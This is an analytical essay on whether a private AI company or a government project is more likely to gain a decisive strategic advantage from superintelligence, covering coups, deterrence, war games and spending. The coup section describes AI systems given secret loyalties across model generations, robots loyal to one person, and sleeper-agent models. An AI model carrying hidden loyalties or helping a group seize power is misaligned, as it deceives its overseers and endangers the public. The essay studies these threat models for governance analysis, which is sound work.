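Kokotajlo thought the AI company would find a way around this, such as hacking ASML, buying it, bribing its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since ASML keeps secrets in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection, and he thought starting again with its suppliers would take many months. He found sabotage more plausible as a way to put pressure on ASML, which would gain nothing by waiting if the leader could stop anyone else from building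 superintelligence for years.

Davidson thinks a company would be better than a country at keeping others from copying its technology, because it is better coordinated. A country contains many companies that profit from selling technology abroad, even when the sales reduce the country's lead. Suppose an American laboratory sells AI to American manufacturers, who use it to invent new robots. The laboratory can also profit by selling the same AI to German manufacturers who copy those robots. If the laboratory had invented the robots itself, selling AI to the German manufacturers would help them copy its own products, and it could refuse to sell.

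This advantage applies when AI spreads through sales. It helps less against theft, and Aschenbrenner thought private companies were almost defenceless against Chinese intelligence.

Davidson's argument also depends on the government leaving the company alone. He expects the company to lobby fiercely, fight antitrust cases in court, make the government dependent on its services, and warn officials that interference would damage the economy. Officials would still have strong reasons to intervene, because a company with that many factories could start making weapons.

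### What the first project could do with its lead

A company that reached superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage without first outgrowing anyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which AGI leads very quickly to superintelligence. The first project to build AGI might then be able to raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say over how its AI behaved. For a period, the project would decide what happened to the whole world, including whether to give power back.

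Forethought describes this as speculative. It depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how much of it takes place inside one project. Forethought also thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government in this way. The company's own government starts with far more force, can watch the company and can seize it once the danger is clear. A state-led project has no such authority above it, though other countries might threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply. So a company would have to get there first and also get through the months in which its own government could still stop it.

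### Taking over a government instead of fighting one

One way to get through those months is to control the government. Kokotajlo's 2019 critics pointed out that an AI project accounts for a tiny fraction of the world economy. He answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population, and ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro did much the same in Peru, and Kokotajlo took this as a sign that Cortés had not just been lucky. He admitted that he was not a historian and had not checked his numbers.

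The critic who raised the point replied that income is a better guide to power in a modern economy, where money buys so much. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, especially from the state of Tlaxcala, so he is a better example of a small group steering larger ones than of victory through superior weapons alone.

In 2025 Kokotajlo described how a company might do this in the United States. The leading laboratory would argue that the country should combine all its AI compute in one project to beat China. The detailed terms would give most of that compute to the laboratory's AI or put the laboratory's executives in charge. Legally, the government would have merged the industry, but in practice one company would have taken over its rivals. Outsiders could find it hard to distinguish this from the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

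A company's leaders could also use force. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions. Forethought warns that advanced AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, and identifies three things that would make this easier.

AI systems with a "singular loyalty" openly obey one person or a small group. A head of state can demand this loyalty more easily than a chief executive where it matters most, because he usually commands the armed forces and can insist that military robots follow his orders. A chief executive may find it easy to get the same obedience from AI inside the company, but those systems have no weapons.

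An AI with a "secret loyalty" appears to serve the army or the civil service while working for someone else. Such an AI is more useful to a chief executive than to a head of state, who would need help from inside the project. An executive could tell the company's AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build it into the generation after that, until the military bought weapons that these systems had designed.

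Government ownership would not remove this danger. In one of the report's scenarios, the US government appoints a scientist to run a single national AI project. He makes its military robots secretly loyal to himself and later orders them to surround the White House.

A head of state or a chief executive could gain exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. The head of state could demand access on national security grounds, especially after merging the country's AI projects. The chief executive would already be close to the AI and might be able to hide how capable it was. When the report came out, companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do.

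Episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), an interview with Davidson, has a similar division. It covers singular loyalty and exclusive access under coups by heads of state, and secret loyalty under coups by companies.

Most of these plots require an army that already uses autonomous weapons. One exception is a plot in which a company secretly builds its own. In another of the report's scenarios, a company automates AI research, raises trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. Some past coups needed only a few battalions because the other units stayed out of the fight. A company could therefore attempt this with far less than half of the world's physical capital.

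The evidence for this view is thin. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very hard to train a prominent model this way without anyone noticing. The plots also assume AI far more capable than any available then. Even a successful coup would give the company's leaders only one state, and they would need to use its taxes and armed forces to dominate the others.

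### The English East India Company

The closest historical example is the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia. By the early nineteenth century it had conquered territory and ruled large parts of India, with a private army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

The East India Company's conquests in Bengal began at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000, but he had conspired with Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, who kept his troops out of the battle. Mir Jafar then became ruler of Bengal with the Company's backing. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the revenue helped pay for more soldiers and conquests.

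This history gives considerable support to the view that a company could gain a decisive advantage. The Company was much smaller than the states it defeated, and it gained power by exploiting their politics and taking over their revenue, as Kokotajlo's argument would suggest. It also had support in Parliament, where some of its shareholders and former officials sat. Parliament made its first serious attempt to regulate the Company 16 years after Plassey, and the Crown took over 85 years after that.

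The East India Company never acted entirely without a state, though. Its charter gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and the Royal Navy and a royal regiment fought beside its troops in 1757. When the Company ran short of money in the early 1770s, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. In 1784 Parliament put a government board in charge of the Company's political decisions. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the next year, under an act of Parliament, the Crown took over the empire that the Company had largely conquered.

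As the rebellion showed, the Company depended on soldiers who could turn against it. AI could change this, because an army of AI systems loyal only to a company would not rebel. But the Company's distance from London makes the example too favourable to companies. News from Bengal took months to arrive, so the Company could start wars before the government heard about them. An American AI company has its offices in the United States, where the police could reach them within hours.

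### Whether governments would let it happen

Kokotajlo himself raised the main objection in 2019, arguing that a company with good enough products would attract attention until someone taxed, copied or nationalised it. He has since become more optimistic about the company's chances, and parts of his later exchange with Davidson can serve as replies to the objection.

Davidson thought taxes would help other countries keep up. If an American company's robots worked in Germany, the German government could tax what they produced and spend the money on AI and new machines. Kokotajlo replied that the leading company would keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell only the second best. It would refuse to sell anything that could turn a customer into a competitor, so the German government would find little worth buying with its tax revenue. This strategy works only while nobody else has comparable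 AI to sell, and whether copying is a threat depends on the same condition.

Nationalisation is harder for a company to escape. Kokotajlo thinks a company might break the law if it expected to get away with it, and that politics could move very fast in a crisis. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who gained and lost great influence in Washington within months in 2025. To stop a company with a six-month lead, officials would have to notice what was happening, agree on a response and carry it out, perhaps while taking advice from the company's AI.

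The Pentagon took action against Anthropic while the military was using Claude. That action fell far short of seizing a laboratory, but it counts against Davidson's suggestion that a company could protect itself by making the government rely on it. *AGI and World Government* predicts that the government would step in if a private company was about to build AGI first. In that case, Forethought expects the result to be a state-led project that officials had set up in a hurry and without other countries.

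## The view that a state makes a decisive advantage less likely

A government that takes over an AI project hurriedly and without involving other countries might make the project less likely to gain a decisive advantage than it was as a company. Officials could slow the research down. Rival governments could start crash programmes or attack the project, and even allies could turn against it. A government might also decide that nobody should gain a decisive advantage, and hold back its own companies. These arguments differ in whose chances they reduce. A government that manages its project badly mostly harms that project and so helps its rivals, whereas a war that destroyed data centres on both sides would set everyone back.

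### What secrecy costs

In *Los Alamos from Below*, a lecture about his time on the Manhattan Project, the physicist Richard Feynman described some young engineers the army had assigned to run calculating machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. Then the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb. They started working nights and inventing better methods, and solved nine problems in three months. Their rate was nine times higher than before, though practice presumably accounts for some of the increase.

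A state AI project would probably have similar rules. Aschenbrenner's secure site would cut researchers off from many of the people they now learn from. Vetting would keep out some good candidates and deter others. If the state also merged the leading companies, it would end the competition that pushes them to try different methods, and there would be no domestic rival whose results could reveal a bad decision. A new president could also change the plan every four years.

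The Manhattan Project is also a good counterexample, because it produced a working bomb about three and a half years after the United States committed to a full programme. A government can avoid some of the bureaucracy by paying companies and leaving the research to them.

The hoarding model shows roughly how much a project could slow down without losing its lead. In the earlier invented example, the leader makes 60 discoveries a year, half of which leak, and stays 90 ideas, or 3.6 months, ahead of the runner-up. Suppose that state security stops every leak but halves the leader's own discoveries to 30. Both projects now gain 270 ideas a year, so the gap stays at 90 ideas, but the runner-up needs four months to close it, which leaves the leader slightly better off. If state security slows the research by the same amount but half of the discoveries still leak, the gap falls to 75 ideas after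 a year and the lead to just over three months.

A slow state project needs secrecy to keep its lead. It also takes longer to build AI good enough to dominate anyone, and in the meantime a company that the state did not take over might find a better method.

### Rivals who expect to lose

The previous calculation assumes the rival project only does research. But in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival governments to use force or threaten it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

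*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from a common view of international politics, that no authority stands above states and each must therefore look after its own survival. It adds that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly", which is close to a decisive strategic advantage. This would overturn the nuclear balance and leave the state's rivals subject to its will. If the state lost control of its AI instead, its rivals would still be in danger, so they have a reason to stop the project whether or not it would succeed. The paper also assumes that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres.

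Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that no power will dare to openly seek a strategic monopoly, because the others would disable its project before it succeeded. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think the leading AI powers are already in it. They don't expect it to stay stable on its own, so they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

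If this argument is right, a state that openly tries for a decisive advantage makes one less likely for itself, and perhaps for everyone. But the historical cases cited for it offer little support. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear arsenals. Even though it had far more nuclear weapons than China, it judged an attack too risky or too harmful to its interests. A government considering sabotage of an American or Chinese AI project today would face an opponent that could already retaliate with nuclear weapons.

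A state could also gain lesser advantages before it reached the one that might provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a weapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. Rivals would have to decide whether to risk a war over subnuclear dominance, and from outside they might not be able to tell whether a project was close to that or to the greater advantage.

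### The Manhattan Trap

An American project might lead to the same confrontation even if Washington wanted it only for defence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

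If the assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. Full-scale nuclear retaliation would be just as bad for them, but they might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, since the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without much risk of such a war. Its adversaries might not realise how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the second assumption. The state might keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible at the scale required. Or the adversaries might believe they could win the race themselves, in which case the contest is close and the state can't count on winning.

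The third possibility looks closest to the situation in 2026. After that September's summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country that expects to catch up would do better to spend more, steal more and buy or build more chips than to attack. A crash programme in China would shrink an American lead but improve China's own chance of a decisive advantage, so the overall chance that one of them gains such an advantage could rise or fall. Sabotage should become more likely if American state backing works well enough to convince China that it has lost.

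War is the first of three obstacles described in *The Manhattan Trap*. The second is that the winner would have to keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman think this is hardest in theory when capabilities grow extremely fast, which a decisive advantage would require. The third is that the state would have to survive the power the AI gave to whoever controlled it, and they expect a successful project to undermine American democracy.

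They give no probabilities, but invented numbers can show how such obstacles combine. If a project has a 70% chance of avoiding a war that stops it, and then a 70% chance of keeping control of its AI, it has a 49% chance of doing both. This calculation leaves out domestic politics because a president or project director who seized power at home would change who held the advantage, as in the coup scenarios, without eliminating it. A private project could also lose control of its AI, so this risk counts against the state only to the extent that an international race makes people more careless than commercial competition does.

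Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, object to a US national project on much the same grounds. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they warn of loss of control, war between great powers and a lasting authoritarian government. They would rather countries work together to build the means to stop AI development.

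Katzke and Futerman also want an agreement, and think states would keep to one. They believe superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", in which each side would most like nobody to race and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspections could solve a trust dilemma by giving each side proof of what the other was doing. They are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Today's frontier companies sell access to their models and train the next ones in the same kinds of data centre, so that separation is hard to imagine unless a state takes over the work.

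### Seeing a bid in time

Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can tell when a project is close to a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this would be harder to detect than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest. A government that watches chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods, and a breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to respond. A false alarm could also start a conflict over a project that was far from a decisive advantage.

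This is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's view that a project on such a scale could not stay secret. Satellites can show that a country has built an enormous data centre, but not how well the research inside is going.

Rapid progress would make sabotage even harder to time. Katzke and Futerman point out that if military capability improved gradually, other states could develop their own AI and keep up, so nobody would be likely to gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage requires an extremely rapid leap, which would also give rivals the least time to notice and act. Sabotage would therefore be easiest to time well when progress was slow and there was less need for it.

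Open state involvement does lower the chance of a decisive advantage in one respect, because rivals could act early on a government's stated aims. A president who announced a new Manhattan Project would give them years of warning, whereas a company that made a breakthrough in an ordinary data centre might give them none.

### Whether a private lead would be less alarming

The premises of both papers concern what an AI could do, not who owns it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". Katzke and Futerman's examples of American talk that might frighten China and Russia include one from the head of a company, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

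American officials also treat the companies' lead as a national concern. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American AI laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese planner would have to assume that Washington could take over an American laboratory, or give it orders, once it had a decisive capability.

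Still, a company's customers abroad get some benefit from its lead, and a company that sells its AI widely looks less like a weapons programme than a secret government site does. Theft matters more than either of these points. If Chinese intelligence can take what it wants from private laboratories, as Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's informants believed, then China has a cheap way to stay close to an American leader and little reason to attack it. If a state took over the project and stopped the theft, China would have to outspend the project, negotiate or use force. Better security would make the project harder to sabotage, but it would also give a rival more reason to try.

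A company's lead would probably cause somewhat less alarm than a state's, but the difference is smaller than it first appears and would shrink as the company's AI improved.

### Forty-three games

Nobody has seen governments respond to a real bid for superintelligence, but people have simulated it in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to build "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. In each game, participants played four or more governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. An expert interviewed the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

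The games' facilitators recalled that American companies usually sided with the US government and Chinese companies with China's. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, so several won and nobody dominated. When one bloc was ahead, the other often used military action to stop it from deploying its AI. Stealing models or methods was among the most common moves. Teams sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan, but disruption to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it.

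Governments in the games tended to react to events and make policy slowly, and US elections disrupted American strategy. But cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation in China or a partnership with companies in the United States. Even then, deception was common. The facilitators came away more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

Much of this agrees with the view that states prevent one another from winning. Companies also tended to join their own government's bloc, which suggests that a purely private lead might not stay private for long. But role-play is weak evidence about either. The results are the recollections of three people who helped to run the game, and who describe what happened "often" or "generally" without giving counts. The designers built a race into the rules, and one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of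 catastrophic risks from AI. Participants who order an attack on a data centre face no real retaliation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders deserves some caution. The games also did not compare a world with state-backed projects to one in which governments kept out.

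### Allies with reasons of their own

If one state held a strategic monopoly, its allies would be as much at its mercy as its enemies. An ally might trust the current US government but would have no protection against the next one.

An ally shut out of a state project can start its own, as Britain did after 1945. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Early in 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952, becoming the second Western nuclear power. Britain remained an American ally, and in 1949 the two countries helped found NATO. A state AI project that withheld its best models from friendly countries might similarly push them to start their own projects. The Canadian and German governments' support for the merger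 of Cohere and Aleph Alpha may be a mild sign of this, though neither company is close to the frontier.

Allies could also refuse to supply a US project, which would then need years to replace what they provide. The United States needs ASML's chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and many of its advanced chips from Taiwan. Katzke and Futerman describe the United States as uniquely placed to build superintelligence "in collaboration with allies".

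The obvious reply is to include America's allies, and some people who favour an American-led effort want a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together, perhaps with private companies doing much of the work. This would give the allies a reason to help and bring more money and skilled people under one direction. It would also give more governments access to the secrets, and possibly a veto over how anyone uses the AI. The coalition would be more likely than the United States alone to gain a decisive advantage, but Washington would have less freedom to use it.

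A promise to respect other countries' independence might reassure those outside the coalition. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* came to think that such agreements between states with opposing ideologies were often necessary for the best outcomes. But whoever held a decisive advantage could break the promise, and everyone would know this when they signed.

States that combined against the leader would need the kind of embargo Kokotajlo described. Governments can enforce an embargo much better than companies can, but they may disagree about whether it is worth imposing, especially if some of them already rely on the leader for protection.

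### A government that stops its own companies

A state can make a decisive advantage less likely even if no foreign government acts, for example through competition law. The company in Davidson's economic argument stays ahead by buying most of the world's AI compute, and a competition authority could forbid this. But such cases are slow, and a company with a six-month lead could finish using that lead before the first hearing. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ruled that Google had broken the law in August 2024.

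Safety regulation could act sooner if the rules were already in place, but the United States has few national rules for frontier AI. Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, companies have until 31 December to appoint an outside auditor, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, and until the end of January to set minimum standards for internal control. An auditor might catch an executive building secret loyalties into a model, but the accord does not limit how capable a model can be. Some politicians want much stricter rules. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told that month's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist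 regulation".

The usual objection to a government regulating AI alone is that a foreign rival would take the lead. In the earlier example with invented figures, one project had a 4% chance of a decisive advantage and its rivals together had 5%. If the government's rules halve the project's chance and the rivals' chance stays the same, the total falls from 9% to 7%. If the rivals' chance rises to 7%, the total returns to 9% and the government has only changed who is likely to gain the advantage. A government that wants to lower the total therefore needs its rivals to hold back as well.

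The United States and China now talk about AI, but they have not agreed to any restraints. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). That month they also agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

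After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to always involve humans in major military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the promise, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Even if both countries kept a promise about who authorises an attack, they would still be free to build the most powerful AI they could. Bessent himself told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

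The incident channel has been worked out in more practical detail, though it is also unfinished. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would likely trigger a notification. Such a channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not stop either from pulling ahead. By making war less likely, it might remove one of the obstacles that Katzke and Futerman expected a leading project to face.

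Meanwhile, the rivalry over chips has sharpened. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. McGuire thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

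The two governments chose 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether that meeting took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. To make a decisive advantage less likely, they would have to agree on a limit to what each country builds and a way to inspect each other's data centres. Neither government has announced plans for such a limit or for inspections.

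## Whether a state can outspend private companies

With no agreed limit on what either country builds, money is the most obvious thing a government can give its own AI project. Kokotajlo argued for government funding in the 2019 comments, after conceding that a company living on investors' money might fall behind in a booming economy. A government could let the AI industry grow by selling and publishing, tax it, and spend the revenue on a secret project that also uses everything the industry publishes. The companies could not outgrow this project, because their growth would increase its funding. He thought it would have more insights than anyone else.

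### Taxing the boom

Suppose the AI sector's annual sales are $1 trillion and double every year. One project keeps its methods to itself and is funded by a fixed $100 billion a year from investors. A state takes 10% of the sector's sales and spends all of it on its own project.

| | Sector's sales | Fixed budget as a share of sales | Yield of a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 trillion | 10% | $100 billion |
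| After 1 year | $2 trillion | 5% | $200 billion |
| After 2 years | $4 trillion | 2.5% | $400 billion |
| After 3 years | $8 trillion | 1.25% | $800 billion |

The first project has kept all its investors, but its share of the sector has fallen from a tenth to an eightieth. The growth in AI spending since 2019 gives some idea of how quickly this can happen. DeepMind was losing a billion dollars a year in 2019. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, which is more than a billion dollars every two days.

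However, the tax slows the sector's growth if the companies would have reinvested the money. With a 10% tax, sales grow by a factor of 1.8 each year instead of doubling. After three years the sector has sales of $5.8 trillion, and the tax raises $583 billion for the state's project. That is still a tenth of the sector's sales, but an untaxed foreign sector that started at the same size is now more than a third larger.

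A steady tenth of total spending isn't necessarily a lead, either. If three companies split the rest equally, each has three times the state's budget. This gap doesn't matter in Kokotajlo's argument, because the companies publish what they learn, but frontier companies now keep many of their best methods private. The state would therefore be one of several developers keeping their research secret.

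As Wei Dai suggested, a company can sell access to its AI while keeping its methods private, much as Google does with its search algorithms. Customers may still be able to copy some of a model's abilities from its outputs. If the company keeps 10% of the sector's sales, its income also reaches $800 billion in three years.

The company does have to serve its customers, and every answer it sells uses chips that could have been used for research. Meta told investors in October that its Muse model was "very compute-intensive to run", though it expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A state project funded by taxes has no customers and can use all its chips for research. This gives it an advantage over a company of the same size, but a much smaller one than the table shows.

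### Four companies and two national programmes

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in capital spending in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

People who want a government AI programme often compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. Each cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, counts everything NASA spent at Apollo's peak and arrives at 0.8%. The Congressional Research Service's figures for 1966, $4.5 billion for NASA including $3 billion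 for Apollo, suggest that NASA's total spending was about 0.6% of GDP.

US GDP in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion. This estimate starts from the $30.5 trillion that Berg and Ho's conversions imply for 2025 and adds recent growth, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation.

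| | Spending in a year, at 2026 scale | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo alone, peak year | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| All of NASA at Apollo's peak | $192–256 billion | 0.6–0.8% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |
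| All four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

Each of the four companies is spending at least as large a share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project did in its most expensive year. The comparison somewhat favours the companies, because not all the money goes into AI, some of the data centres are abroad, and many of the chips serve cloud customers. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

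The companies are also running short of cash. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left from their operations after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Investors are getting nervous. The day after Alphabet's October results, its shares fell almost 13% and it lost $500 billion of market value, its worst trading day ever, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

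These companies sell their products to most of the world, but their income still can't cover the cost of building. A company that spent $200 billion a year and sold nothing would need extraordinarily patient investors. In 2019, Kokotajlo guessed that a leading project could go about five years without sales, which looks much too long at this scale.

But investors are still paying. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Bank of America's estimate for the largest data centre operators goes up to $1.163 trillion, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

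### What the two governments spend

The US government's best-known AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, as Zhang explains in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), though its launch drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much in a little over two days.

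Most of the mission's work has little to do with building frontier models. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, government laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. The $159 million for Phase II pays for projects such as modelling a fusion device and extracting rare-earth elements. AI companies and other industry partners have promised the mission $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, so private companies are subsidising this government AI programme.

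The Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. By late November Congress had not passed a budget, so the department was still spending at 2026 levels. Tax revenue rises automatically in a boom, but Congress has to vote to spend it. Until it does, the mission has the kind of fixed budget that Kokotajlo expected would make a company fail.

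The government could afford to spend far more. All federal research and development, including defence, costs about $200 billion a year, or 3% of the federal budget, according to The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology*. That implies a total budget of about $6.7 trillion, so an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would take about 2% of it. The federal government also paid for an average of 55% of the country's research between 1953 and 1990, compared with about 18% in 2022.

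Kokotajlo's tax could also raise the money. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX had combined sales of $645 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to LaC News24. A 10% tax on sales at that level would raise about $258 billion a year, roughly what NASA's peak share of GDP would be worth today by Berg and Ho's figures. It would also take nearly half of the seven companies' profits, and much of it would fall on sales of products such as phones and advertising.

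China's government appears to be spending more than the Genesis Mission, but much less than American companies. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) has backed its first projects, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). In June, government agencies were also drafting a 2 trillion yuan (about $300 billion) plan for a national network of computing hubs, according to The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026). Spread over five years, that would be about $60 billion a year, less than Amazon spent in a single quarter.

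Chinese state money also reaches AI companies through venture funds. Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the state has committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. Foreign investors used to provide much of China's venture funding, but their share of deal value fell from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. Some of the new public money has therefore probably replaced private money that left.

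Some of this money may be poorly spent. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years, and some Chinese investors fear a bubble. Wang sees the spending as industrial policy, since the government used state capital in a similar way to build up its solar panel and electric vehicle industries. A less established source, Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026), puts all Chinese AI investment this year at $139 billion. If that figure is about right, the whole country is investing less than a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend.

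### Epoch's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho worked out what the US government could build if it started a project that brought private AI chips under one organisation and spent a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They assumed ample political support, and neither predicted nor recommended such a project.

The first calculation assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. In 2025, a dollar bought enough of an Nvidia H100 chip to do 22 billion arithmetic operations a second, and the calculation assumes that this improves by 30% a year. It also assumes that the project trains one model for 100 days, uses 40% of the chips' capacity, and doubles its speed by using less precise arithmetic. The project could then use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations to train the model.

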